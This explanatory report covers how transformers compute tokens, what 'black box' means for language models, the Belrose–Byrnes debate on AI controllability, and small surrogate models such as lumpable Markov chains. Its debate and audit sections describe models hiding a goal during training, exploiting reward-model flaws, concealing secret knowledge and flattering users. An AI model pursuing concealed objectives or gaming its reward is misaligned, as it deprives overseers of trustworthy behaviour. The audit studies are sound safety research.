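# Black-box and white-box views of large language models, and when a small dynamical model can describe one

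## What a language model computes, by layer and by token

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants and coding agents run on these models, most of which use the transformer design. Engineers train the network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers stored inside it, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

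People often call a large language model a black box, a system known only through its inputs and outputs, although anyone with a copy can print every parameter. Some researchers look for a surrogate, a simpler model that reproduces some stated part of the larger one's behaviour. This report considers surrogates that are small dynamical models, each made up of a short list of numbers and a rule for updating it. To follow that work, a reader needs to know how a transformer processes text, plus a little linear algebra and statistics.

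### From a prompt to the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the prompt "So long and thanks for". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each word in this prompt is one token, so there are five. The software splits some longer or rarer words into several tokens. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, the last two being "em" and "powers".

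The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The original transformer of 2017 used 512 numbers per token. Models such as GPT-2 add a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens in a different order. The prompt is now five lists of numbers, which the model's layers revise one after another. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Transformers usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

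Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it, twice. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, turned into words:

middle state = hidden state + Attention(hidden states of this token and all earlier ones)

new hidden state = middle state + Feedforward(middle state)

Attention is the only step that passes information between tokens. For each token, the layer multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update "for", the layer takes the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of that token's query with the key of each of the five tokens. It scales these five scores and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the five value vectors, multiplies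 that sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state of "for". A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel; the original transformer had eight per layer.

The feedforward step works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Most current models rescale the vector to a standard size before each attention step and each feedforward step, which is called layer normalisation.

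Since every step is an addition, the last hidden state equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and feedforward steps. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split the score of a predicted token into one contribution per component. The split is exact if the final rescaling is treated as fixed, but it explains less than it seems to, because the size of each contribution depends non-linearly on the contributions of earlier layers.

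In a full-sized model, these vectors have too many dimensions to draw. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, one head and two-dimensional hidden states, so each vector can be plotted as a point on a plane. Its vocabulary has 12 tokens, the integers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After each plus sign, the model must output the most recent even number. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop and reduced the error rate from about 90% to nearly zero.

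Given the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the trained model should answer 6. The query of the final plus sign has its largest dot product with the key of the 6, so attention puts most of its weight on the 6 and outputs nearly a copy of its value vector. Adding this output to the plus sign's own vector gives a point in the region of the plane where the output step assigns 6 the highest probability. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed one trained model from one random start, and they do not expect two numbers to suffice for real language, but a large model performs the same operations.

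After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If those were the only four tokens, logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 would produce these figures. So would the same four logits with 10 added to each, because softmax responds only to the differences between them.

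To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities. Users can adjust these probabilities by dividing all logits by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature below one sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above one flattens it; a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58. In an example Cho and colleagues ran on GPT-2, the most likely token, "visualize", had a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a higher one. The software can also discard all but the most likely tokens before drawing, or always take the top one, which is called greedy decoding.

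Suppose the draw gives "all". That token joins the input, and the computation runs again on six tokens. The next token is now "the" with probability 0.77 and "your" with probability 0.17. The model produces a long answer by repeating this loop hundreds or thousands of times.

### What later tokens cannot change

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token's update draws only on that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" means the road. A causal transformer has the same hidden states for "it" in both sentences, at every layer, because the texts are identical up to that point. It can resolve the ambiguity only in the hidden states of later tokens.

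A new token leaves all earlier hidden states unchanged, so the software can store their keys and values instead of recomputing them. Later tokens can use what layer 30 has computed for an earlier token from layer 31 upward, but never at layer 10. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token that the model outputs.

### Layers, tokens and sentences as clocks

A dynamical model needs a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. For a language model, researchers define "next" in at least three ways.

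The layer clock treats each layer, from first to last, as a time step within a single prediction, and the state it tracks is the hidden state of one token. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) takes this view and follows the last token of the prompt. Every layer has its own weights, so the function that updates the state changes at each step, unlike the law of gravity that governs a planet's motion. The number of steps is also fixed, so questions about where the state would settle in the long run have no direct meaning on this clock.

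When we count by token, each step adds one token to the text. The weights stay the same, but attention covers all the text so far, so the model has more to process at each step. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call movement from token to token "horizontal" and movement through the layers "vertical". To track horizontal movement, they record the newest token's hidden state at a fixed layer. That vector alone is generally not a full state, meaning enough numbers to predict what comes next, because the next prediction also depends on stored vectors from earlier tokens. Unless decoding is greedy, the next token also depends on chance.

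The sentence clock suits models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each tick is one sentence, which may be dozens of tokens long. Jaca and colleagues split the generated text into sentences and ran each through a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into one vector. The resulting path describes the text, not the interior of the model that wrote it. The clock is also the analyst's choice, since the architecture treats a full stop like any other token.

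A finding about how computation proceeds from layer to layer does not always apply from token to token, or the reverse. For example, a rule that predicts how a disturbance spreads through the layers does not predict the next sentence. A good model of how an argument proceeds from sentence to sentence may also leave out everything that happens inside a layer.

### Linear maps, rank and Jacobians

A linear map turns one list of numbers into another using only weighted sums. For example, one linear map sends (a, b) to (2a + b, 3b). It sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 3), and it sends their sum, (1, 1), to (3, 3), which is the sum of the two results. Doubling the input also doubles the output. The weights, written in rows as (2, 1) and (0, 3), are the map's matrix. An affine map applies a linear map and then adds a fixed list of numbers.

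The layers of a transformer are not linear. If they were, one could multiply their matrices together and replace the whole stack with a single matrix. A linear map's output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input. Softmax, the function inside the feedforward step, and the rescaling of vectors all break this rule. For example, setting negative numbers to zero turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0, so the outputs add up to 1, but the inputs add up to 0, which stays 0.

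The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. For example, in the three-by-three matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), each row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). For an input (a, b, c), the output is (s, 2s, 3s), where s = a + 2b + 3c. The single number s determines the whole output, so the rank is 1. Changing the last entry from 9 to 9.01 raises the rank to 2, although the matrix has hardly changed. For measured data, it is therefore usually more useful to ask how closely a low-rank matrix can reproduce the given one. The miniature model of Mahajne and Moldwin has a built-in rank limit because it computes 12 logits from two numbers. Apart from a fixed offset, those logits can vary in at most two independent directions.

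A Jacobian extends linear maps to nonlinear functions. It is the matrix that approximates how the output changes when the input changes slightly from a particular point. For example, the function that sends (a, b) to (a², ab) has output (9, 6) at the point (3, 2), and its Jacobian there has rows (6, 0) and (2, 3). If a rises by 0.01, the predicted change in the output is (0.06, 0.02) and the true change is (0.0601, 0.02). If a rises by 1, the predicted change is (6, 2) and the true change is (7, 2). At the point (1, 2), the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (2, 1) instead. A Jacobian is therefore a local description, and its error grows with the size of the change and the distance from the point where it was computed.

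Automatic differentiation computes a transformer layer's Jacobian exactly from the layer's formulas, and Jaca and colleagues did this for parts of the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Nettasinghe and Joseph instead estimated the Jacobian by nudging the hidden state slightly up and slightly down, then dividing the difference in output by the difference in input. Because a layer adds its result to the incoming vector, its Jacobian is the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged) plus the Jacobian of the part added. The Jacobian of several consecutive layers is the product of their individual Jacobians.

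Jaca and colleagues also tested how far this local picture holds. They disturbed a token's vector by different amounts and measured the disturbance deeper in the network. In the middle layers, its size grew as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give 1. For very small disturbances, rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic hid this pattern. The effect across tokens was much less smooth. Under greedy decoding, a disturbed and an undisturbed run typically produced the same tokens for a while, differing only in their hidden states. Then at some step the top candidate differed, and the two texts separated abruptly. Roughly a tenth of the pairs behaved in other ways. A Jacobian can describe how the hidden states differ before the texts separate, but it can't describe the separation because the choice of a token is discrete.

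### Measures of fit

Suppose a surrogate predicts the effect of a push at each of four layers, and the true effects are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The same predictions score very differently on three common measures.

| Predicted effects | Pearson | Spearman | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2, 1, 3, 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10, 20, 30, 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −184 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the paired values come to lying on a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. The predictions 1, 2, 3, 4 have a Spearman correlation of 1 even though the prediction for the largest effect is off by 6. Neither correlation depends on scale, so the predictions in the bottom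 row have a correlation of 1 on both measures despite being ten times too large.

R² does take scale into account. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's sum of squared errors to that of a constant guess, the mean of the true values (here 4). A perfect prediction scores 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a worse prediction than that scores below 0, with no lower limit. Some authors use R² for the square of the Pearson correlation, which can never be negative, so it is worth checking the definition before comparing figures.

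The usual measure for comparing whole probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the model's probabilities and q for the surrogate's, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). It is zero if the distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, the model's four probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A surrogate that gives 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.005, and one that gives every token 0.25 has 0.17. A surrogate that gives 0.01, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 has 1.35, nearly all of it from the tiny probability it assigns to "all", the model's most likely token. Exchanging p and q reduces the last figure to 0.54. Researchers normally report an average over many contexts, and a low average can include a few contexts in which the surrogate gives almost no probability to the model's most likely token.

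## What calling a language model a black box means, and whether it is one

People who call a language model a black box can mean that engineers fitted it to data instead of deriving it from known laws, that they themselves cannot see inside it, or that nobody can explain why it behaves as it does. A model can be a black box in one of these senses and a white box in another. In much of the public argument about language models, people don't distinguish between the three.

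### Models fitted to data

The term "black box" comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described an engineer who receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer can apply any voltage to the input, record the output, and try to deduce what the box contains. Ashby thought that people are often in this position. For example, a child learns to open a door by working the handle, without seeing the mechanism that moves the latch. He also showed that even a complete record of inputs and outputs determines the mechanism only up to isomorphism. Two boxes built from different parts look the same from outside if their states correspond one to one and change in corresponding ways.

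The mathematician Norbert Wiener described both black boxes and white boxes in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*. His black box performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, but the observer need not know anything about the structure that performs it. His white box is a network that an engineer has built to a known plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener wanted to build white boxes that behave like a given black box, which is close to what researchers do when they build a surrogate.

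Engineers now apply the colours to models as well as to devices. Suppose someone wants to predict the temperature of a heated room an hour ahead. Physics suggests this rule:

next temperature = T + a(T_out − T) + b·u

Here T is the room's temperature, T_out is the temperature outside, and u is the heater setting. With a = 0.1 and b = 2, a room at 18 degrees will be at 19 degrees an hour later if it is 8 degrees outside and the heater is set to 1. A white-box modeller calculates a and b from the building plans. A grey-box modeller keeps the equation but estimates a and b from temperature records. A black-box modeller drops the equation and fits a flexible formula to the records, such as a weighted sum of the last ten temperatures and heater settings.

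By this test, every large language model is a black-box model of text. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B came from training, not from rules of grammar or a list of facts. The same is true of a commercial model that customers can reach only through an interface, and it would still be true if its developer published the weights. An engineer who wants to model the network itself, rather than text, knows the exact equations of every layer if they have the weights. They can derive a surrogate from those equations, fit one to the network's outputs, or take the surrogate's form from the equations and fit its parameters.

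### Access to the internals

Whether a model is a black box, in the sense of access, depends on who is observing it. Anyone with enough hardware can download Llama 3.1 405B, print its hidden states, compute its Jacobians and change its weights. Customers who use a model through an interface can only send and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, while engineers at the company that runs the model can read everything in it.

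Access to a model also comes in degrees. An interface that returns logits reveals more than one that returns only text, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without showing them the resulting weights. Methods described as "black-box" may need different kinds of access, so it helps to check which kind a given method needs.

### Understanding why it behaves as it does

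In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tests how well people understand a language model by asking why it reliably answers "apple" to some prompt and not "banana". He writes that finding a satisfying, intuitive answer might take him decades. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, and programmers often need only minutes to explain odd behaviour in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Byrnes finds closer parallels in biology. A plant breeder may produce a cabbage that needs less water and has oddly coloured stalks without knowing the reason for the colour, and doctors prescribe effective drugs whose mechanism nobody has worked out.

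Having the weights is not enough to pass this test. Trott, who writes explanatory essays on language models, compares the weights to a map of every neuron and connection in a brain. The map would help a neuroscientist, but they would still need to observe the brain during particular tasks. For Trott, understanding a model means knowing how it behaves in different contexts and how its components produce that behaviour.

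Researchers have reached this kind of understanding for some narrow behaviours. One of their tools is activation patching, which Trott demonstrates on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In his first prompt, John and Mary go to the store, John buys milk, and the text breaks off after "gave it to". The next word should be "Mary". In the second prompt Mary buys the milk, so the next word should be "John". The model's preference can be expressed as

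ln(P(Mary) / P(John)) = z_Mary − z_John

where z again stands for a logit, and the softmax's denominator cancels. Trott runs the model on both prompts and stores the hidden states. He then runs the second prompt again, but overwrites the hidden state of one token at one layer with the corresponding one from the first run. If the preference moves back towards "Mary", that hidden state carries information that matters for the choice.

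In the early layers, replacement had the most effect at the name of the person who buys the milk, where it amounts to editing the prompt. In later layers it had the most effect at the final "to", so by then attention had moved the relevant information to the last token. Trott also patched individual attention heads. Head 9 in layer 9 moved the prediction towards "Mary", and head 10 in layer 7 moved it the other way. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, had used similar experiments on a task of this kind to assign roles to GPT-2's heads, such as keeping track of the names and copying the one that is not the subject.

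This is an explanation in terms of parts, but it covers only one sentence pattern in a small model. Trott warns that a head that appears to have a narrow function in one experiment may have a more general one. Patching also requires access to the model's hidden states, because the experimenter has to overwrite them.

Developers with full access to current models admit that they lack such explanations for most behaviour. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes his industry's products in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) as powerful systems "that we do not fully understand". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this lack of understanding is almost unprecedented in the history of technology. Academic researchers also described it to the US government in Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, adding that it prevents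 people from building many ambitious applications.

Tech Policy Press' *The black box myth* argues that some behaviour companies present as mysterious has a known explanation: a model given text about a certain kind of conduct tends to generate more text of that kind. It limits the black-box claim to how the connections inside the network produce the result. The objection is fair, but this kind of explanation rarely predicts which of two plausible answers a model will give.

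| Meaning of "black box" | Model with public weights | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fitted it to data | Yes | Yes |
| The observer cannot read its internals | No | Yes for customers, no for the developer |
| Nobody can explain most of its behaviour | Yes | Yes |

### The argument that networks are white boxes

In 2023, an argument about whether AI will remain under human control turned partly on these words. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, introduced what she called the white box argument. Nora Belrose led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory. Later that year she and Quintin Pope developed the argument in *AI is easy to control*, an essay that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Its steps are these:

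1. Engineers can read and change everything inside a neural network at almost no cost.
2. Nobody can do this with a human or animal brain.
3. Training methods turn this access into precise influence over what the network does.
4. People already shape children and pets fairly well without such access, so AI should be easier to control.

Belrose supports the opening premise by arguing that a network is a computer program, and that people can analyse and manipulate programs "however we want at essentially no cost". Her critics agreed that displaying or altering a weight takes almost no effort, but disagreed that analysing a network is that easy. A trained network resembles a program with billions of unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Specialists have needed weeks or months to work out small parts of old models. Most software engineers would call a terabyte of compiled code closer to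 a black box, even though they could step through every instruction.

Belrose answered that the easy operation is running an optimiser on the network, and that this is sufficient for good-enough alignment, meaning a system that does what its developers intend. She regards interpretability as a bonus. She also sees an important difference between networks and compiled code: a network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so software can calculate which small changes would improve it. This calculation isn't possible for compiled code, so a programmer has to analyse the code before changing it usefully. With this answer, Belrose supports her claim about manipulation but gives up most of the claim about analysis.

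Hardly anyone disputed the premise about brains. Belrose points out that electroencephalography and functional MRI measure neural activity only coarsely, and that electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Byrnes agrees, and adds that even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and control them all in real time.

Belrose and Byrnes disagree about what the success of child-rearing shows. Belrose treats rewards and role models as crude black-box methods that still work quite well. Byrnes gives most of the credit to evolution, which equipped children with drives such as compassion before any parent intervened. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, similarly argues that a child already wants things similar to what its parents want. If Byrnes and Samin are right, child-rearing is weak evidence about training a system that starts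 without those drives.

Belrose anticipates part of this in her essay. She says the brain's innate reward system does a rough form of white-box training, because it updates neural circuits directly by simple rules, and that engineers play the same role for AI. Byrnes replies that engineers' reward signals approximate adults' preferences, which are very different from innate drives. In a comment under his post, Belrose says she meant only that engineers update the network's circuits directly.

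The premise about training concerns gradient descent, the standard method. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect a chosen score. The list of these effects is the Jacobian of the score with respect to the weights. The software then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats the process. Belrose argues that a network's circuits can hardly escape this procedure, because the calculation covers every part of the network. If some circuits were devoted to a secret plan to kill people, they would not help the score, and training would tend to convert them to something useful. She also relies on gradient descent's tendency to find the simplest solution that performs well.

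Samin thinks this fails for a sufficiently capable system, which could have a goal unrelated to human welfare and understand that it must score well during training to achieve it. Training would then improve its ability to score well but put no pressure on the goal. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on Byrnes's post. He accepts that white-box access is an advantage people lack with one another, but argues that the score may measure what looks good to human evaluators. Training could then favour errors too subtle for them to catch. Both objections concern the choice of score, and full access to the weights does not fix a bad choice. Neither Belrose's essay nor these replies offered an experiment that could settle the matter for systems much more capable than people.

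Pope later explained what "white box" meant in the joint essay. A critic had written that having the weights is very different from understanding what happens inside, and that slow progress in interpretability undermines the hope that access gives. Pope replied that the essay's argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that an optimiser that can use a system's internals controls it better than one that cannot, even if the optimiser's user has no idea how the system works.

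On that definition, networks are white boxes. But people can be able to change a system without being able to explain it, or the reverse. Someone can adjust a sealed box by turning knobs on the outside without knowing how it works inside. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone can quickly learn how its metal strip bends with heat and operates a switch.

Byrnes concluded that people should stop using both terms and state the facts instead. Developers can see every weight and run gradient descent, but they may need decades to explain a single output. He thinks neither fact alone justifies optimism or pessimism about AI. He also argues that the essay's case relies on features of current language models. Engineers can reset a language model between experiments, but a system that changes its own weights as it works would differ from the one they tested. Belrose disagreed,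 saying that her argument holds wherever engineers use white-box optimisation and that they can include continued learning in their experiments.

### A claim to the House of Lords

Legislators have also received evidence that confuses access with understanding. UK Parliament's *Large language models* page records an inquiry that a House of Lords committee opened in July 2023. In its evidence to the inquiry, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz noted that advocates of safety rules often describe AI models as black boxes whose reasoning is not transparent, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm said this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

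*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that the firm had made the same claim in a 2023 briefing to the US president, without saying which advances it meant. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal mechanisms of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Trott quotes him as calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter to the president, said he had not proofread it. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded the claim was wrong.

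Trott adds that Andreessen Horowitz, on its own website, listed interpretability among its big technology ideas for 2024 and asked why models say the things they do. Publishing weights solves the problem of access, but the firm's evidence referred to the logic behind a model's conclusions. A year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by more than two dozen researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, still listed unsolved problems.

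### What internals add to an audit

Access to a model's internals may help an auditor check it for dangerous or hidden tendencies, even if that access does not bring understanding. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue for such access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send prompts sees a limited sample of behaviour and may miss failures that rare inputs trigger. With gradients, the auditor can search for such inputs efficiently. With the weights, they can also study the model's components separately and fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that it refuses to use.

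Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They suggest ways to provide internal access without handing over a copy of the weights, such as an interface that lets auditors run their analyses on the developer's machines. They base their argument on a review of existing methods and did not run the same audit with and without access.

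A 2025 experiment came closer to doing so. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed aim. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers taught their chatbot that reward models have 52 specific flaws, all invented, and trained it to exploit them. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even in dishes where it does not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

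The result is consistent with the argument for access, but it can't show how much the weights contributed. The unsuccessful team was the only one without access, and it lacked the training data as well as the weights. The successful teams used that data along with internal analysis and ordinary prompting.

Later comparisons are less favourable to internal methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński, Emil Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One family, for example, behaved as if the user were female but would not admit to knowing the user's sex. A second language model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret using various techniques. In most settings, the best technique was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. This doesn't require access to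 the weights, only an interface that lets the user start the answer. Techniques that read the hidden states also beat simple baselines.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, uses a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The paper compares an AI agent's success rates when it audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other language models to produce varied prompts. Some tools supplied good evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's results, so part of the difference may come from how well the agent used them.

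In both studies, the researchers had implanted the behaviour themselves and made sure that it affected the model's outputs. Prompting has a fair chance of revealing such a behaviour. It would be much less likely to reveal one that appears only after a rare trigger, which is the case that concerns Casper and colleagues most. The experiments so far indicate that access to internals can help an audit, but they do not show that it usually works better than good questioning.

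### How far understanding can go

Amodei recalls that researchers long thought it impossible to understand what happens inside neural networks, until Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, began trying systematically. In his 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal of having interpretability methods that reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Such methods would be useful well before anyone could explain every output. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, also doubted that explaining single outputs would take decades. He expected a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools in less than ten years, if developers do not keep switching to architectures that work differently.

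Belrose thinks a large network is too complex to hold in one's head, so no complete description of it will be intuitive. She thinks researchers can still interpret selected components, and that different interpretations may suit different purposes, as with readings of a poem.

Specialists are now similarly divided. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely towards methods that make measurable progress on specific safety problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks a full account of a mechanism is worth pursuing because it is more likely to remain valid when models change.

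Others question whether an explanation in terms of parts is the right standard. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a forum essay, defends the phrase "black box" because people can learn little more from the weights alone than from an encrypted computation. It accepts that this does not hinder the training algorithm, which can act on every weight. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that understanding a network in the essay's sense means replacing a dense web of causes with a sparse one that has a handful of labelled parts. By that standard, 1a3orn argued, people do not understand the weather or rocket exhaust either, yet they can forecast the weather and engineer the exhaust. 1a3orn would rather study how training data shape behaviour. Another participant answered that someone who wants to know how a car performs should both drive it and look under the bonnet.

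The comparison with weather distinguishes labels that make sense to a person from accurate predictions. A small dynamical model aims first at prediction, and whether a successful one would count as understanding is a separate question. Access to a language model's parameters does not by itself provide a small model of its behavior. Someone who read the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at one per second would need about 12,800 years and would still have no shorter rule for what the model does. In the heated room, however, a tenant who records the heater setting and the indoor and outdoor temperatures can estimate a and b without seeing the building plans. Researchers have similarly built small surrogates of language models from the models' answers to queries, without reading the weights.

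## What a small model must preserve to summarise a large one

The tenant's formula for the heated room is a surrogate whose state is a single number. The real room is more complicated: the air in each corner has its own temperature, and the walls store heat. The tenant replaces all this with a thermometer reading, updates the reading with the formula, and uses the result as a forecast. Every dynamical surrogate has the same three parts:

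- a map φ that compresses the large system's state x into a small state z = φ(x)
- an update rule g that takes z and the next input u and gives the next small state
- a readout h that turns z into the quantity of interest, such as a temperature or the logits of the next token

Let F be the large system's own update. The surrogate is exact if, for every state x and input u,

φ(F(x, u)) = g(φ(x), u)

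and if h(φ(x)) always equals the quantity of interest. On the left, the large system takes a step and the map compresses the result. On the right, the map compresses first and the small rule takes the step. If both orders give the same answer for every state, the surrogate stays exact for any number of steps, because each step starts from a correct small state.

The tenant's formula does not meet this condition. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees on two mornings, with the same heater setting and the same weather, but on one of them the walls are cold because the heating has been off all weekend. The formula predicts 19 degrees for both mornings, but the room will end up cooler on the morning when the walls are cold. No other rule that uses only the thermometer reading, heater setting and weather could be right on both mornings, since all three are the same. The tenant can add the temperature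 of the walls to the state, or use the formula only when the walls are warm.

The equation alone is easy to satisfy. A map that sends every state to zero satisfies it, with the rule "stay at zero", but the result carries no information about x. A map that leaves x unchanged also satisfies it, but the state is no smaller. The hard part is finding a small state that satisfies the equation and also determines the quantity of interest.

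### Merging states

Ashby worked through this condition for machines with a finite number of states in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. One of his machines has five states. At each step, a changes to e, c changes to a, and d changes to b, while b and e stay as they are. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). K always changes to M, L always changes to K, and M stays, so the simplified machine is still predictable. Another observer sees only P (a, b or c) and Q (d or e). P sometimes changes to Q and sometimes stays, depending on a difference this observer cannot see. Ashby expected such an observer to look for finer distinctions until the unpredictability disappeared.

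He called a successful simplification a homomorphism. In his most familiar example, whether a product is odd or even depends only on whether its factors are odd or even. This rule is a tiny part of the truth about multiplication, but it is complete within itself. A table of the products of 2 and 4 is incomplete, because it gives 8 and 16 as results but doesn't cover multiplying by them.

A simplification can also change which statements are true of a system. The five-state machine has two resting states, b and e, but an observer who merges them sees only one. Ashby concluded that a very large system has no unique behaviour independent of a given observer, because valid simplifications of it can have incompatible properties. Two researchers who compress the same language model in different ways can therefore reach different conclusions about its dynamics without either making a mistake.

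The same idea applies to systems that involve chance. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. In *Finite Markov Chains*, Kemeny and Snell (1976) call a chain lumpable for a given grouping of its states if the groups themselves form a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever the original chain starts. They proved that a chain is lumpable exactly when, for any two groups, all states in the first have the same total probability of moving into the second.

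One example is a Markov chain for the weather in the Land of Oz. Rain or snow follows a nice day, with probability 1/2 each. After a rainy day, the probabilities are 1/2 for rain, 1/4 for nice weather and 1/4 for snow. After a snowy day, they are 1/2 for snow, 1/4 for nice weather and 1/4 for rain. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because a nice day follows either of them with probability 1/4. The merged chain gives the correct average wait from a bad day to a nice one, which is four days, but it can't be used to predict when it will next snow. Nice weather and snow can't be merged, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4.

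### A merger that works and one that fails

Consider a chain with states A, B and C and these probabilities:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

B and C behave differently, but both return to A with probability 0.3, so we can merge them into one state, D. The merged chain moves from A to D with probability 0.2 and from D to A with probability 0.3. It gives the correct probability of being in A after any number of steps, and in the long run it spends 60% of its time there.

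Kemeny and Snell also state the test in matrix form. Multiplying the matrix of probabilities, P, by a matrix V adds up the columns within each group, which here gives the rows (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying the result on the left by VU, where U averages over each group, replaces the rows for B and C with their average. The chain is lumpable exactly when this changes nothing, that is, when VUPV = PV. The equation for one step implies the same equation for every later step, as *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) shows for chains that run in continuous time.

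Now change C's row to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). B still returns to A with probability 0.3, but C does so with probability 0.6, so the merger fails. Someone who wants a two-state surrogate anyway has to choose one number for both, and the average is 0.45. This table compares the true probability of being in A with the surrogate's prediction:

| Steps | True, starting in B | True, starting in C | Surrogate, starting in D |
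|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
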